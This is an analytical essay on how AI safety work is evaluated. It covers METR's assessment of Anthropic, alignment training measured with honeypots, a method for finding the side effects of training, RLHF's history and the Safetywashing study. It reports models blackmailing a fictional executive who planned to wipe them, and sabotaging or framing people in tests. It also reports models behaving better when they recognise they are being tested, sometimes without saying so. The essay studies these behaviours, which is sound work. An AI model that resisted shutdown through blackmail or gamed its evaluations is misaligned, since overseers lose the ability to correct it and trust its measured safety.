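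Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's scaling policy, wrote on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Brinsa reports that McCandlish also admitted the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR did not endorse Anthropic's reason for the redactions and noted that readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

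The reason for the redactions is serious. If Anthropic has found a way to do AI research twice as fast, a public description could help every competitor do the same, which people who worry about the pace of AI should not want. Evaluators can also lose secrets. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key for using public AI models from it earlier in 2026 and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, so an outsider can't tell which ones are for safety and which are for profit.

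A second reader with no tie to either organization could narrow the problem by reading the full text and reporting whether each redaction was necessary and whether METR's conclusions followed from the evidence. Anthropic could also agree to publish the redacted passages after a year or two, when competitors would have little to learn from them. Publication then would be too late to affect decisions about the current models, but METR would know that people would eventually check its work.

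Many people have accepted the conclusion without seeing the evidence. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) said that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to "an independent monitoring group". Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that METR's report had led many people to expect powerful AI sooner. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without much human help.) METR had seen no clear bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, and Mowshowitz complained about the redactions on this point.

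### The five parts of evaluator independence

Whether METR was independent depends on which part of independence one means.

| Part of independence | Terms in this case | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free use of its models | Fairly strong |
| Who grants access | Anthropic, which could refuse individual requests | Weak |
| Who picks the question | METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic wrote the threshold and the report that METR reviewed | Fairly strong |
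| Who controls publication | METR published its conclusions, and Anthropic could redact the evidence | Mixed |
| Who may end the relationship | Anthropic gives access voluntarily and can withdraw it | Weak |

METR's finances leave it better placed to be independent than most evaluators, who usually work for a fee. It announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it would survive losing Anthropic's free tokens (the units of text by which AI companies measure and charge for use of their models). In this assessment, it used the tokens mostly for data analysis. METR has also worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which have given it access and tokens too, so it is less dependent on any one company but no less dependent on the industry.

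METR seems to have wanted to ask this question anyway, since it plans to spend some of the new money on tracking recursive self-improvement. A company choosing the question alone might have preferred one with an answer it was more comfortable with.

The publication rules were stricter for Anthropic here than in some of METR's other work. In September, METR (2026) published a short evaluation of Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 model, for which it was also unpaid. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could "review and edit the text", and METR signed off on the final version. Readers can't tell which words came from Anthropic. Redaction is better in this respect because it leaves a visible gap, and the sentences around it are still the evaluator's own.

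The Mythos evaluation also shows how much outside evaluation depends on whom a company gives access to. METR could use the model for ten business days, while Britain's AI Security Institute, which also relies on voluntary access, did not get it. The White House had asked Anthropic not to give the institute access, so the company was not simply choosing the evaluator it preferred.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, has since announced wider access for METR: a METR team would get access similar to that of employees, and METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six team members received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can still require some redactions. Anthropic's definition of independence rules out evaluators who hold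 shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. People who work in Anthropic's offices on its computers do depend on it operationally, at least in the everyday sense, but it is hard to see how else they could examine systems that Anthropic can't let leave its premises.

### Can an evaluator serve as cover?

Some critics think this arrangement is worse than having no evaluator, because if the public thinks someone is already watching Anthropic, it may see less need for a regulator with real powers. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not. The essay responds to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had compared embedded evaluators with the government supervisors who work inside some banks. A bank can't remove its supervisors, but Gyges argues that Anthropic can remove METR whenever it likes, and that METR's staff know this.

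Much of the essay is about personal and financial ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with ties like these would probably have to withdraw from an audit. The essay also traces $10 million of METR's funding through a RAND program to Coefficient Giving, whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to its president.

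These ties are a reason for caution, but they don't show that anyone changed a finding. Gyges suspects that the donors expected the RAND money to end up at METR, but admits that this can't be proved. The point about staff numbers is easier to check, since METR tells the press it has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands. Two and a half people are too few to supervise a company of that size, though they can investigate one question over eleven weeks.

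METR's record is some evidence against the charge that it is only a cover. In March it disclosed that a staff member had found several new weaknesses in the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. It said publicly in May that Anthropic's reasoning was inadequate, and in November that the August report had understated the acceleration. METR kept its access after the March and May findings, and Anthropic widened that access in October.

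None of these findings did Anthropic much harm, however. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. The headline result, that Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before, may have worried people who fear advanced AI, but it would probably please prospective investors. A finding that delayed a major release or drove away a large customer would be a better test of METR's independence. An evaluator that wants to be invited back may also be careful about what it asks for, and the published report would not show this. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models. It may not have needed them, or it may have expected Anthropic to refuse.

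Cotra (2026), writing for herself and not for METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that verifying and auditing are valuable roles for outsiders, but that people discuss them as if the science were further along than it is. An accountant can audit a company because there are rules for what counts as revenue. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standard claims about it that someone could check. A good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to do well on the benchmark. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish the evidence itself, so that people don't have to trust anyone's private judgment.

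This is a good argument, and it means Gyges is partly right, because an evaluator can't act as an auditor without standards to audit against. It also counts against METR's November report, where readers have to trust a private judgment on the most important points. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to a summary in EconoTimes. Hugging Face is in early discussions with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator. Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can currently repeat the main analysis, because much of the data is secret.

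Anthropic could not alone make the choice Gyges presents between METR and a real regulator. Without METR, the public would still have had no regulator in November 2026, and only the August report's "not yet" to go on. But the harm Gyges fears would happen in legislatures, where lawmakers might put off creating a regulator because METR seems to be doing the job. An evaluator of METR could look for this by checking how often companies and politicians cite outside evaluators as a reason not to pass a law.

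### When the standard-setter is also the verifier

A government could deal with the problem of access by requiring companies to accept evaluators, but it can weaken independence in another way. Critics of the trusted-partner scheme in US Executive Order 14409 object that it combines the roles of standard-setter and verifier. A verifier that also sets the standard has a stake in it. If a model passes every test and then causes a disaster, the tests may have been wrong, and whoever wrote them has an incentive not to say so. The verifier may also prefer standards that are easy to check over ones that are hard to check but matter more.

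Anthropic sets its own standard and METR checks how the company applies it, but this formal separation of roles shouldn't reassure anyone. In November, METR called it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the early warning threshold, but it can't make the company lower that threshold or attach stricter consequences to it.

METR also has a smaller version of the conflict that the critics see in the American scheme. Under its old name, ARC Evals, it helped Anthropic write the first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, and that September it explained publicly why it found such policies promising. The threshold for accelerated research has changed since then, and METR has been willing to criticize how Anthropic reports on it. But if the underlying problem is that companies are allowed to write such policies for themselves, METR would have to criticize an idea it helped create.

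## Alignment training and the effects nobody was testing for

Ajeya Cotra has warned that a good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that a model learned the benchmark. Anthropic found something in its own models that fits this warning. Alignment training is meant to make an AI model behave as its developers intend. Like a larger safety program, a round of this training has a goal, such as less lying, and a test of that goal. It also changes the model in ways the test doesn't measure.

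Researchers who study this training have an advantage over people who evaluate public programs. Canada's evaluators had to ask professors to imagine what would have happened without the program. Researchers can keep a copy of the model from before the training, give both versions the same prompts, and see how the model would have responded without the training.

### Training a model not to blackmail anyone

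In 2025 Anthropic reported that AI models from several companies sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional tests. In one scenario, a model that handles a company's email learns that the company plans to wipe it and that the man in charge of the wipe is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose him. Researchers call a test like this a honeypot, because it tempts the model to misbehave.

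*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of training this behavior out of Anthropic's Claude models. The tests were three honeypots in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests on average.

The obvious remedy was to train Sonnet 4 on scenarios like those in the test. The researchers generated tens of thousands and used about 10,000 in which the model resisted the temptation. After this training, Sonnet 4 still misbehaved 15% of the time. They then produced new examples by instructing the model to think about honesty, rules and human oversight, and deleted the instructions before training. The model behaved equally well in both sets of examples, but in the second it was more likely to explain its ethical reasons.

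The researchers also wrote conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks Claude for advice. The model has no tools in these conversations and nothing to gain or lose.

| Training data | Amount of text | Misbehavior in the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None added | None | 22% |
| Good behavior in test-like scenarios | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with better reasoning | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
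| The same, with more examples | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users on ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

A goal-based evaluator who saw only the honeypot results would rate the last two methods equal, apart from the cost. But training on test-like scenarios brought no improvement in Anthropic's automated audit, which looks for a wider range of misbehavior. The model trained on advice did best overall.

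The test-like training was therefore arguably worse than useless. Before it, Anthropic could see from the high blackmail rate that something was wrong with the model. Afterward the rate no longer showed this, though most of the problem remained, which is an example of Goodhart's law. Anthropic released two models trained this way, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but Kutasov and colleagues found that in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, a later model that did not get this training.

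### Why advice might work better than practice

The researchers argue that a model needs to learn why an action is right as well as which action to take. The drop from 15% to 3% supports this fairly well, since the examples in both sets showed good behavior and differed mainly in the reasoning. The researchers found a similar effect in the advice data. Claude had revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When they skipped this step, the rate rose from about 1% to 19%. This is weaker evidence, because a revision can improve an answer in many ways besides its reasoning.

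The researchers also looked into why the models had blackmailed people. Most of Claude 4's safety training used human feedback on ordinary chats, in which the model had no tools. The researchers think that in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on what it had read before that training, including science fiction about dangerous machines. In one sabotage test, Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

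If that is right, training on different documents should help. The researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well, none of them designed for the honeypots. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, which is still almost one test in five. This model started with much less safety training, so the 19% isn't comparable with the figures in the table. In experiments on a smaller Claude model, the gains from the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for good answers.

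The audit result is better evidence for the advice method than the 1% honeypot result. The researchers used the honeypots to compare many sets of training data, so the winner's score probably makes it look slightly better than it is. The audit also covers only a finite list of failures, and Anthropic's staff wrote the constitution, the training data, the honeypots and the audit, so the company set every criterion. However, they did publish a result that reflects badly on two of the company's products.

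It is harder to tell how much these methods improved the models people use. Every main Claude model since Opus 4.5 has scored better on alignment, but Anthropic changed several other parts of its training at the same time. Kutasov and colleagues warn that Opus 4.5's score of 0% on the blackmail tests does not guarantee safety in other situations.

### How often does good behavior carry over?

Seven months later, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, gave a more pessimistic assessment. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

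This is consistent with the May results. The earlier experiments showed that some training carries over, at least in older models, and that the most obvious kind doesn't. Lindsey was describing what usually happens. The post explains why the team chose this research, and poor generalization is a good argument for funding it, but a company has little reason to exaggerate the weakness of its own safety training.

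There is also evidence that training aimed at specific tests can improve results beyond them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods to improve scores on public safety benchmarks. Each agent worked on one of ten failures, such as deception or flattering the user. The best methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer audit conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger.

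The two studies probably differ in how far the training had to generalize. A model that learns not to deceive people on several benchmarks has to generalize only a little to stop deceiving them on another. The audit at Anthropic covered many kinds of misbehavior that had little to do with honeypots. Chen and colleagues also had each agent improve scores on several benchmarks at once, which makes it harder to succeed by learning the quirks of one, and their headline results come from the strongest methods the agents found. Training against a test may be reasonable for a narrow, well-understood fault, as Kutasov and colleagues also believe. It is riskier when the test measures only one symptom of a broader problem.

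### Looking for changes without saying what they are

Even a broad audit looks mostly for faults that somebody has thought of. A model could stop blackmailing people and start lecturing them, or become vaguer about medicine, and an audit for misaligned behavior might find nothing wrong. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, describe a way to search for such changes without listing them first. It has six steps:

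1. Collect a large set of prompts and group them by subject.
2. Give the same prompts to the original model and the changed one, with the same settings.
3. For each group, show another AI model about 20 answers from each version and ask it to describe how they differ. This description is the hypothesis.
4. Show a second AI model the hypothesis and one new answer, without revealing which version wrote it. Ask for a score from 0 to 100, where 100 means the answer definitely came from the original.
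5. Repeat this with many new answers, and keep the hypothesis only if the scores separate the two versions better than chance would.
6. Ask an AI model to sort the surviving hypotheses into themes.

The fourth and fifth steps matter because a language model can always propose a difference between two sets of texts. The researchers check each hypothesis on answers to new prompts, which removes differences that existed only in the first 20. They also have to account for how many hypotheses they test. If the two versions were identical and the researchers tested 135 hypotheses, about 7 would pass an ordinary 5% significance test by chance. They therefore used a stricter rule, which aims to keep false findings to 5% of the hypotheses that pass. The procedure costs about nine cents per hypothesis.

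This is close to goal-free evaluation, and in some ways stricter than the human version. The AI model that writes the hypotheses compares two sets of texts, and its instructions leave out the purpose of the change, much as Scriven's screener keeps a program's goals from the evaluator. Unlike most of Youker's twelve cases, the method also has a comparison group.

People's goals can still influence the results through the choice of prompts. One of the three prompt sets that Pope and colleagues used covers 135 traits and opinions, including narcissism and a desire for power, because other researchers had wanted to measure them. A person also still has to decide whether each effect is good or bad.

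To check that the method could find real differences, the researchers planted some. For each of 36 personas, they told one copy of a model to answer like a particular kind of person, such as a Hindu or someone who wants power, and left the other copy alone. They ran each persona four times. In every run, at least one group of prompts unrelated to the persona led to a hypothesis that identified it, and on average 65% of those groups did. An AI judge decided whether a hypothesis matched the persona, and it agreed with two human raters about as often as they agreed with each other. But an instruction to play a role is a large change, and training may have much subtler effects.

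### A score that hardly moved

The researchers' example about narcissism shows what a benchmark can miss. They compared a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, with a version trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. The standard benchmark gives a model narcissistic statements and measures how likely it is to answer "Yes" rather than "No" when asked whether it agrees. The probability of a "Yes" was only 3.6 percentage points higher for the trained version. Someone who saw only that result would conclude that the training had hardly affected narcissism in the model.

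The full answers were very different. According to the hypothesis, the original model bluntly agreed or disagreed and mixed in anecdotes, tangents and flattery, while the changed model analyzed the statement step by step, discussing its terms and social consequences. When the second AI model used this hypothesis to score new answers, it told the two versions apart with an AUC of 0.90.

AUC, or "area under the curve", is the probability that a random answer from the original model scores higher for looking like the original than a random answer from the other version, with ties counting as half. Random scoring would give 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

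Suppose three answers from the original model score 90, 70 and 40, and three from the changed model score 60, 30 and 20. Pairing each original answer with each changed one gives nine pairs. The 90 and the 70 are each higher than all three changed scores, and the 40 is higher than two of them. The original answer scores higher in 8 of the 9 pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

With only six answers, that result could be luck. The researchers used 120 answers for each hypothesis about this model, 60 from each version. If the scores were meaningless, the AUC would typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.05. An AUC of 0.90 differs by 0.40, about eight times as much.

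A high AUC means that the versions are easy to tell apart, not that the difference matters. If only one version began every answer with "Well," the AUC would be near 1, but the difference would be harmless. A high AUC also doesn't mean that every part of the hypothesis is true. The hypotheses tend to combine several differences because more clues make the guessing easier. When the researchers shortened the hypothesis about narcissism to a single sentence, its AUC fell to 0.75.

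The example is also only partly a side effect, because anyone who trains a model on step-by-step reasoning expects it to reason step by step. It was more surprising that the new version more often rejected harm and supported human supervision. Pope and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's model had learned this from human feedback and that it carried over with the reasoning, which would make it a good side effect.

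### Ten new facts, and a lot about Albania

The researchers tested three kinds of change, each on a different small Llama model:

| Change | Trait prompts (135 hypotheses) | Sentence openings from Wikipedia (50) | Questions about common misconceptions (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 passed | 25 passed | 13 passed |
| Editing ten facts | 41 passed | 37 passed | 13 passed |
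| Removing knowledge of Harry Potter | 0 passed | 10 passed | Fewer than 1 passed |

The figures are averages over three runs. The second row shows most clearly how a change can meet its goal and still go wrong. The researchers altered ten facts by directly editing the model's internal numbers. One edit made the model say that Abel Seyler was living in Tirana when he died. Accuracy on the ten facts rose from 36% to 98%, and the benchmark scores for the 135 traits moved by an average of only about 0.015.

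By those measures, the edit was precise. But the edited model often drifted into Albanian, Belarusian or Soviet politics. When completing a sentence about an entertainer, it tended to describe the person as a political figure. It also seemed more likely to justify harm and deception. The Albanian material almost certainly came from the edits. The change in ethics needs more checking, because it is one of the themes an AI model drew from the hypotheses that survived testing, and the researchers didn't test the themes themselves.

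Removing Harry Potter had milder effects. The model's answers about values and personality did not detectably change, but it more often left sentences unfinished or completed them with vague or false statements. An evaluator who used only the trait prompts would have found no side effects.

None of the three changes is alignment training. The obvious next step would be to compare Sonnet 4 with the two versions Anthropic trained, one on test-like scenarios and the other on ethical advice. Both versions scored about 1% in the honeypots, and the method might show what else changed, such as whether either became preachy or too cautious.

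### Rare failures and short answers

The method's main weakness, illustrated by the Harry Potter result, is that it finds only behavior that the prompts bring out. Each answer was also limited to 112 tokens and replied to a single message. Blackmail in the Kyle scenario requires a model to read several emails, notice an opportunity and act on it, so nothing like it could have appeared in these answers.

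The method is designed to find a model's typical behavior, so it can easily miss rare failures. This is a problem for safety, because a bank or a hospital may care more about the worst thing a model does in a year. Suppose training gives a model a dangerous habit that appears in one answer in a thousand. The chance of seeing it among the 20 answers behind a hypothesis is about 2%. Even if it did appear and the AI model noticed it, the hypothesis would fail the next step, because 999 answers in 1,000 would not help identify which version wrote them.

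The results also depend on which AI model does the scoring. For the edited model, about 29 hypotheses per set of prompts passed with the researchers' usual scorer, but only 14 passed with one alternative and 17 with another. Under all three scorers, training on another model's reasoning produced the most change and removing knowledge of Harry Potter the least. The overall pattern therefore seems reliable, but any single hypothesis that barely passes or fails does not.

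### When a model recognizes the test

Both methods of evaluation assume that a model behaves the same whether or not someone is testing it. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Faking*, found that this is often false. They gave open models harmful requests disguised as role-play and checked the models' written reasoning for signs that they had recognized a test. When the researchers told DeepSeek-V3 that it was undergoing a formal evaluation, its share of safe responses rose from 55% to 100%.

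Telling a model about the test is a strong hint that real evaluators wouldn't give. But some models recognized the test without being told, and larger ones generally did so more often. Recognizing a test did not always make a model safe. With access to records of earlier tests, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned being tested in 92% of cases, but only 7% of its responses were safe. A model that behaves better during a test may have learned this from text about students and job applicants, who also behave differently when assessed, so Fan and colleagues don't assume it is scheming.

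A model can also recognize a test without writing anything about it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one AI model to translate another's internal activity into words, and a third to reconstruct the activity from those words. When they used this method during an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases where the model had apparently recognized a test without saying so. The translations can be wrong, so the researchers checked these cases with other methods. Silent recognition may become more common, because Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

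The danger in goal-based evaluation is that a score can improve when behavior in real use doesn't. Suppose a model misbehaves 20% of the time in real use and in tests it doesn't recognize, but only 2% of the time in tests it recognizes. If it recognizes half the tests, its measured rate is 11%. Training then makes it recognize 90% of the tests and changes nothing else. The measured rate falls to 3.8%, and the developers wrongly conclude that they have removed about two-thirds of the problem. Training on thousands of honeypots could have this effect, since it also teaches a model what a honeypot looks like. This might partly explain why Anthropic's test-like training did so little outside the test, but the experiments don't settle it.

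Keeping the criteria secret gives goal-free evaluation little protection here, because a model can behave more carefully as soon as it detects signs of being watched. The side-effect method has the same problem, because many of its prompts are obviously survey questions. Even if the changed model really is more honest in surveys, a reader could wrongly conclude from that result that it is more honest with customers.

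Evaluators can reduce the problem by using prompts from real work and by checking a model's internal activity to separate the tests it recognized from those it did not. If it behaves well only on the tests it recognized, the overall score is misleading. The best evidence would come from comparing what the old and new versions did in ordinary use. AI companies hold the records of that use, and to read them, outside evaluators would need the companies' permission and a way to protect customers' privacy.

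## Learning from human feedback: a safety method with commercial effects

Researchers can compare a trained model with a copy from before the training, but they can't make the same comparison for a whole line of research because there is no copy of the world in which it never happened. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People worried about AI safety did much of the early work on this training method, which later helped turn chatbots into a mass product.

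Reinforcement learning trains a program by giving it points for doing well. Often nobody can write down a good rule for awarding the points, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) bases them on people's choices. People pick the better answer in each of many pairs. A separate model, called the reward model, learns to predict their picks, and the AI is then trained to get high scores from it.

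If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the reward model predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂). Equal scores give 50%, and scores of 2 and 1 give about 73%. If people prefer the first answer only 60% of the time, training moves the two scores closer together.

### What its early researchers wanted

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to video games and simulated robots. Contractors compared pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and usually chose between them within five seconds. About an hour of these comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognize but hard to describe in a formula.

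The researchers gave a safety reason for the work. An AI given a simple reward may earn the points without doing what the programmer wanted, and they thought that communicating "our actual objectives" would be a significant step toward solving this. In the same introduction, they argued that the method could greatly expand the uses of reinforcement learning. Commercial usefulness was therefore not strictly a side effect, although nobody in 2017 was promising a chatbot. The project succeeded at both the safety goal and the goal of wider use.

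Paul Christiano, the first author, later described a more ambitious goal in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He writes that he always expected simple versions of the method to run into trouble, because people can't reliably judge what a very capable AI is doing. He wanted to get the basic version working so that researchers could move on to that problem, for instance by having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. It is much less clear whether RLHF achieved this goal.

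### From a backflip to ChatGPT

There is good evidence that RLHF improved AI assistants, because researchers could compare models with and without it. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small language model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. The models trained with RLHF also produced about a quarter fewer toxic answers when told to be respectful, but did no better on tests of bias.

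It is harder to say how much RLHF contributed to the popularity of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. The bank UBS estimated ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January, and its analysts could not recall a consumer internet app that had grown faster. But it was also free, easy to use and based on a better model than most people had tried.

Comparing two OpenAI models comes close to isolating the effect of RLHF. OpenAI released text-davinci-002 without full RLHF, then text-davinci-003 with it, and Christiano judged the difference modest. However, OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 on answers that human reviewers rated highly, which is a simpler kind of human feedback, and the company may have changed other things between the two versions.

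The other comparison is with Sydney, the early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became notorious for hostile replies. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, called Sydney "economically unviable" and took it as a sign of how chatbots would behave without RLHF. His argument relies on a guess by the blogger Gwern about how Microsoft trained Sydney. A commenter who accepted the guess replied that Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly, since it kept repeating itself in a way that older models without RLHF did not.

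The last link, from ChatGPT to money and talent, has the weakest evidence. Habryka guessed in a comment thread that ChatGPT raised investment in AI by about $10 billion, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft, and that RLHF accounted for at least half of ChatGPT's effect.

Some of the new attention went to safety. The research organization FAR.AI held its first workshop on alignment a few months after ChatGPT's release, and its *AI in 2025* describes an "explosion of interest in alignment work" since then. Over 300 people came to its December 2025 workshop. Anyone who blames RLHF for attracting people to AI should also give it some credit for this interest in alignment.

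### Christiano's defense and the replies

Christiano concludes in his essay that early work on RLHF was valuable. He writes that researchers learn more about how a method fails by building it than by arguing about it, and that most of the more advanced proposals use the same parts. He thinks the downside was small because RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line", and simpler training on good example conversations would have worked nearly as well. His wild guess was that all his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 sped up the arrival of powerful AI by perhaps a few days.

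He also argues that holding back useful methods only stores up progress for later. If ChatGPT had appeared two years later, it would have run on a much stronger model, and investment would have increased more suddenly.

Habryka answered that he had spent two years warning people that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling AI, and that ChatGPT had proved him right. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), Nielsen argues more broadly that practical alignment work speeds up AI by making it more acceptable to governments and others. He admires Christiano's honesty but thinks Christiano only partly faces up to this. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Nielsen applies the same argument to much of alignment research. *What just happened?*, an essay by someone sympathetic to the field, argues that alignment research is not now reliably good for the world under any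 common definition of the term.

Another commenter argued that Christiano's work on RLHF either made no difference, because other people would have developed it anyway, or did harm, because it made him responsible for the commercial boom. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters even if someone else would have done it eventually, and that the harm has to be weighed against the benefits before calling the net effect negative. Both replies are correct, but the first applies to harms as much as to benefits. If developing RLHF early helped safety research, it may have helped the industry too.

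### How soon would others have done it?

Christiano can claim the benefit and discount the harm without contradicting himself. The safety work began in 2017, but large sums of money came in only after ChatGPT. If other companies would have developed RLHF by 2022 for their own reasons, his team gave safety researchers about five extra years with the method and gave the industry almost nothing.

The history partly supports him, as somebody would surely have scaled up learning from human feedback. Christiano and colleagues wrote that their approach was basically the same as one other researchers had published in 2012 and 2014, and they cited experiments with human feedback from as early as 2009. By 2019, the survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* covered learning from preferences as one of several established ways for people to guide a program.

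It is less certain that they would have applied it to language models by 2022. Habryka pointed out that no other company focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF system before ChatGPT, except Anthropic, many of whose staff came from OpenAI. Christiano answered that John Schulman's team, which he believed had built ChatGPT, would have done RLHF or something equally good without him. Habryka objected that Schulman also cared about safety and might have held back if someone had persuaded him of the commercial risk. This objection is fair, because Christiano needs an example from outside his own circle to show that industry would have applied RLHF to language models on its own.

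The five extra years may also have been worth less than they seem. Christiano concedes that most of the follow-up research didn't work well on the models of the time. He had expected methods like debate to produce interesting results on models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need. Safety researchers could have worked on something else in the meantime, and he calls this the most compelling argument against the work's impact.

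Christiano and Habryka ended up close on the amount of money. Christiano first called the $10 billion increase unreasonable, but he was willing to accept it when he learned that Habryka was counting all AI investment. Habryka put that total at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, which made the increase only 2 to 5%. They still disagreed about its effect. Christiano estimated that powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later without ChatGPT's release. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the new money would go more directly into building the most advanced systems.

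The table applies these estimates to show how much the verdict depends on the assumptions. For Habryka's side, it uses 12 weeks, the middle of his range, and attributes half of that to RLHF. For Christiano's, it uses 2.5 weeks and attributes a tenth, an invented share that represents his view that RLHF mattered little. The weeks of safety research are also invented, since neither of them estimated any.

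| What would have happened without this work | Powerful AI comes sooner by | Safety research gained | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others develop RLHF just as soon | 0 weeks | 0 weeks | None |
| Others develop it later, but chatbots do nearly as well without it | 0.25 weeks | 4 weeks | 3.75 weeks better |
| The same, but early safety research on it was no use | 0.25 weeks | 0 weeks | 0.25 weeks worse |
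| Others develop it later, and chatbots do much worse without it | 6 weeks | 4 weeks | 2 weeks worse |
| The same, but the safety research was more useful | 6 weeks | 10 weeks | 4 weeks better |

Christiano and Habryka argued mostly about the second column, but the third matters as much and has the least evidence. The table also depends on the unproven assumption that a week of safety research exactly makes up for a week of lost time. It leaves out what people gained from better assistants, which a goal-free evaluator would count.

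Christiano thinks the stronger case against safety researchers is that some of them helped train large language models at all. Dario Amodei, who also worked on the 2017 paper, has confirmed that the safety team he started at OpenAI did the early work on scaling up these models. If Christiano is right, evaluating RLHF alone could miss the larger part of the safety team's commercial effect.

### The "Safetywashing" study

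The question of what would have happened anyway also applies to safety scores. If models do better on a safety benchmark whenever they become more capable, a rising score is weak evidence that safety research achieved anything. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how often this happens. The title refers to presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety.

The researchers used principal component analysis to combine each of 26 chat models' results on twelve capability benchmarks, such as mathematics and general knowledge, into a single capability score. This method gives more weight to the benchmarks that best separate the models, and the score captured about 71% of the variation in the results. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 100% means the order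 is the same, 0% means there is no relation, and -100% means the order is reversed. With five models, swapping the top two in one ranking would lower the correlation from 100% to 90%.

Scores on ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognizes everyday moral considerations, had an 82% correlation with capability. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of only 67.5% with one another, so ETHICS was in effect another capability test. Resistance to sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, had a -67% correlation with capability, so more capable models were usually more sycophantic. The trend was nearly the same in base models, which haven't had chat training, so RLHF, which is often blamed for sycophancy, can't be the only cause.

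Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. One of them, MT-Bench, had a correlation of 79%. It grades conversations by criteria meant to match human preferences, which RLHF also trains for. A company could therefore report better "alignment" on MT-Bench just by training a bigger model.

The researchers want safety work to be judged by what it adds beyond general progress. By that standard, safety researchers should not work on problems that making models bigger will solve anyway. The standard follows an older idea, differential technological development, which *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) describes as holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones.

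A reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), which summarized the study, raised the most serious objection to it. More capable models tend to be newer, and their developers may have put more safety work into them. The safety research that the correlation is supposed to discredit could therefore be partly responsible for it. One of the study's authors agreed that the correlations don't show causation and might not hold for future models. The results for base models weaken this objection a little. Their scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, had a 70% correlation with capability, compared with 81% for chat models, so most of the pattern was there without any chat training.

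Another reader noted that a correlation doesn't measure the size of the gains. If scores rose only from 50 to 52 as models became far more capable, the correlation could still be 100%, but nobody could advertise much progress. "Around half" also depends on which tests count as safety benchmarks. The study included GPQA, a set of very hard science questions that most people would call a capability test, because researchers use it in experiments on supervising AI.

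### What later studies found

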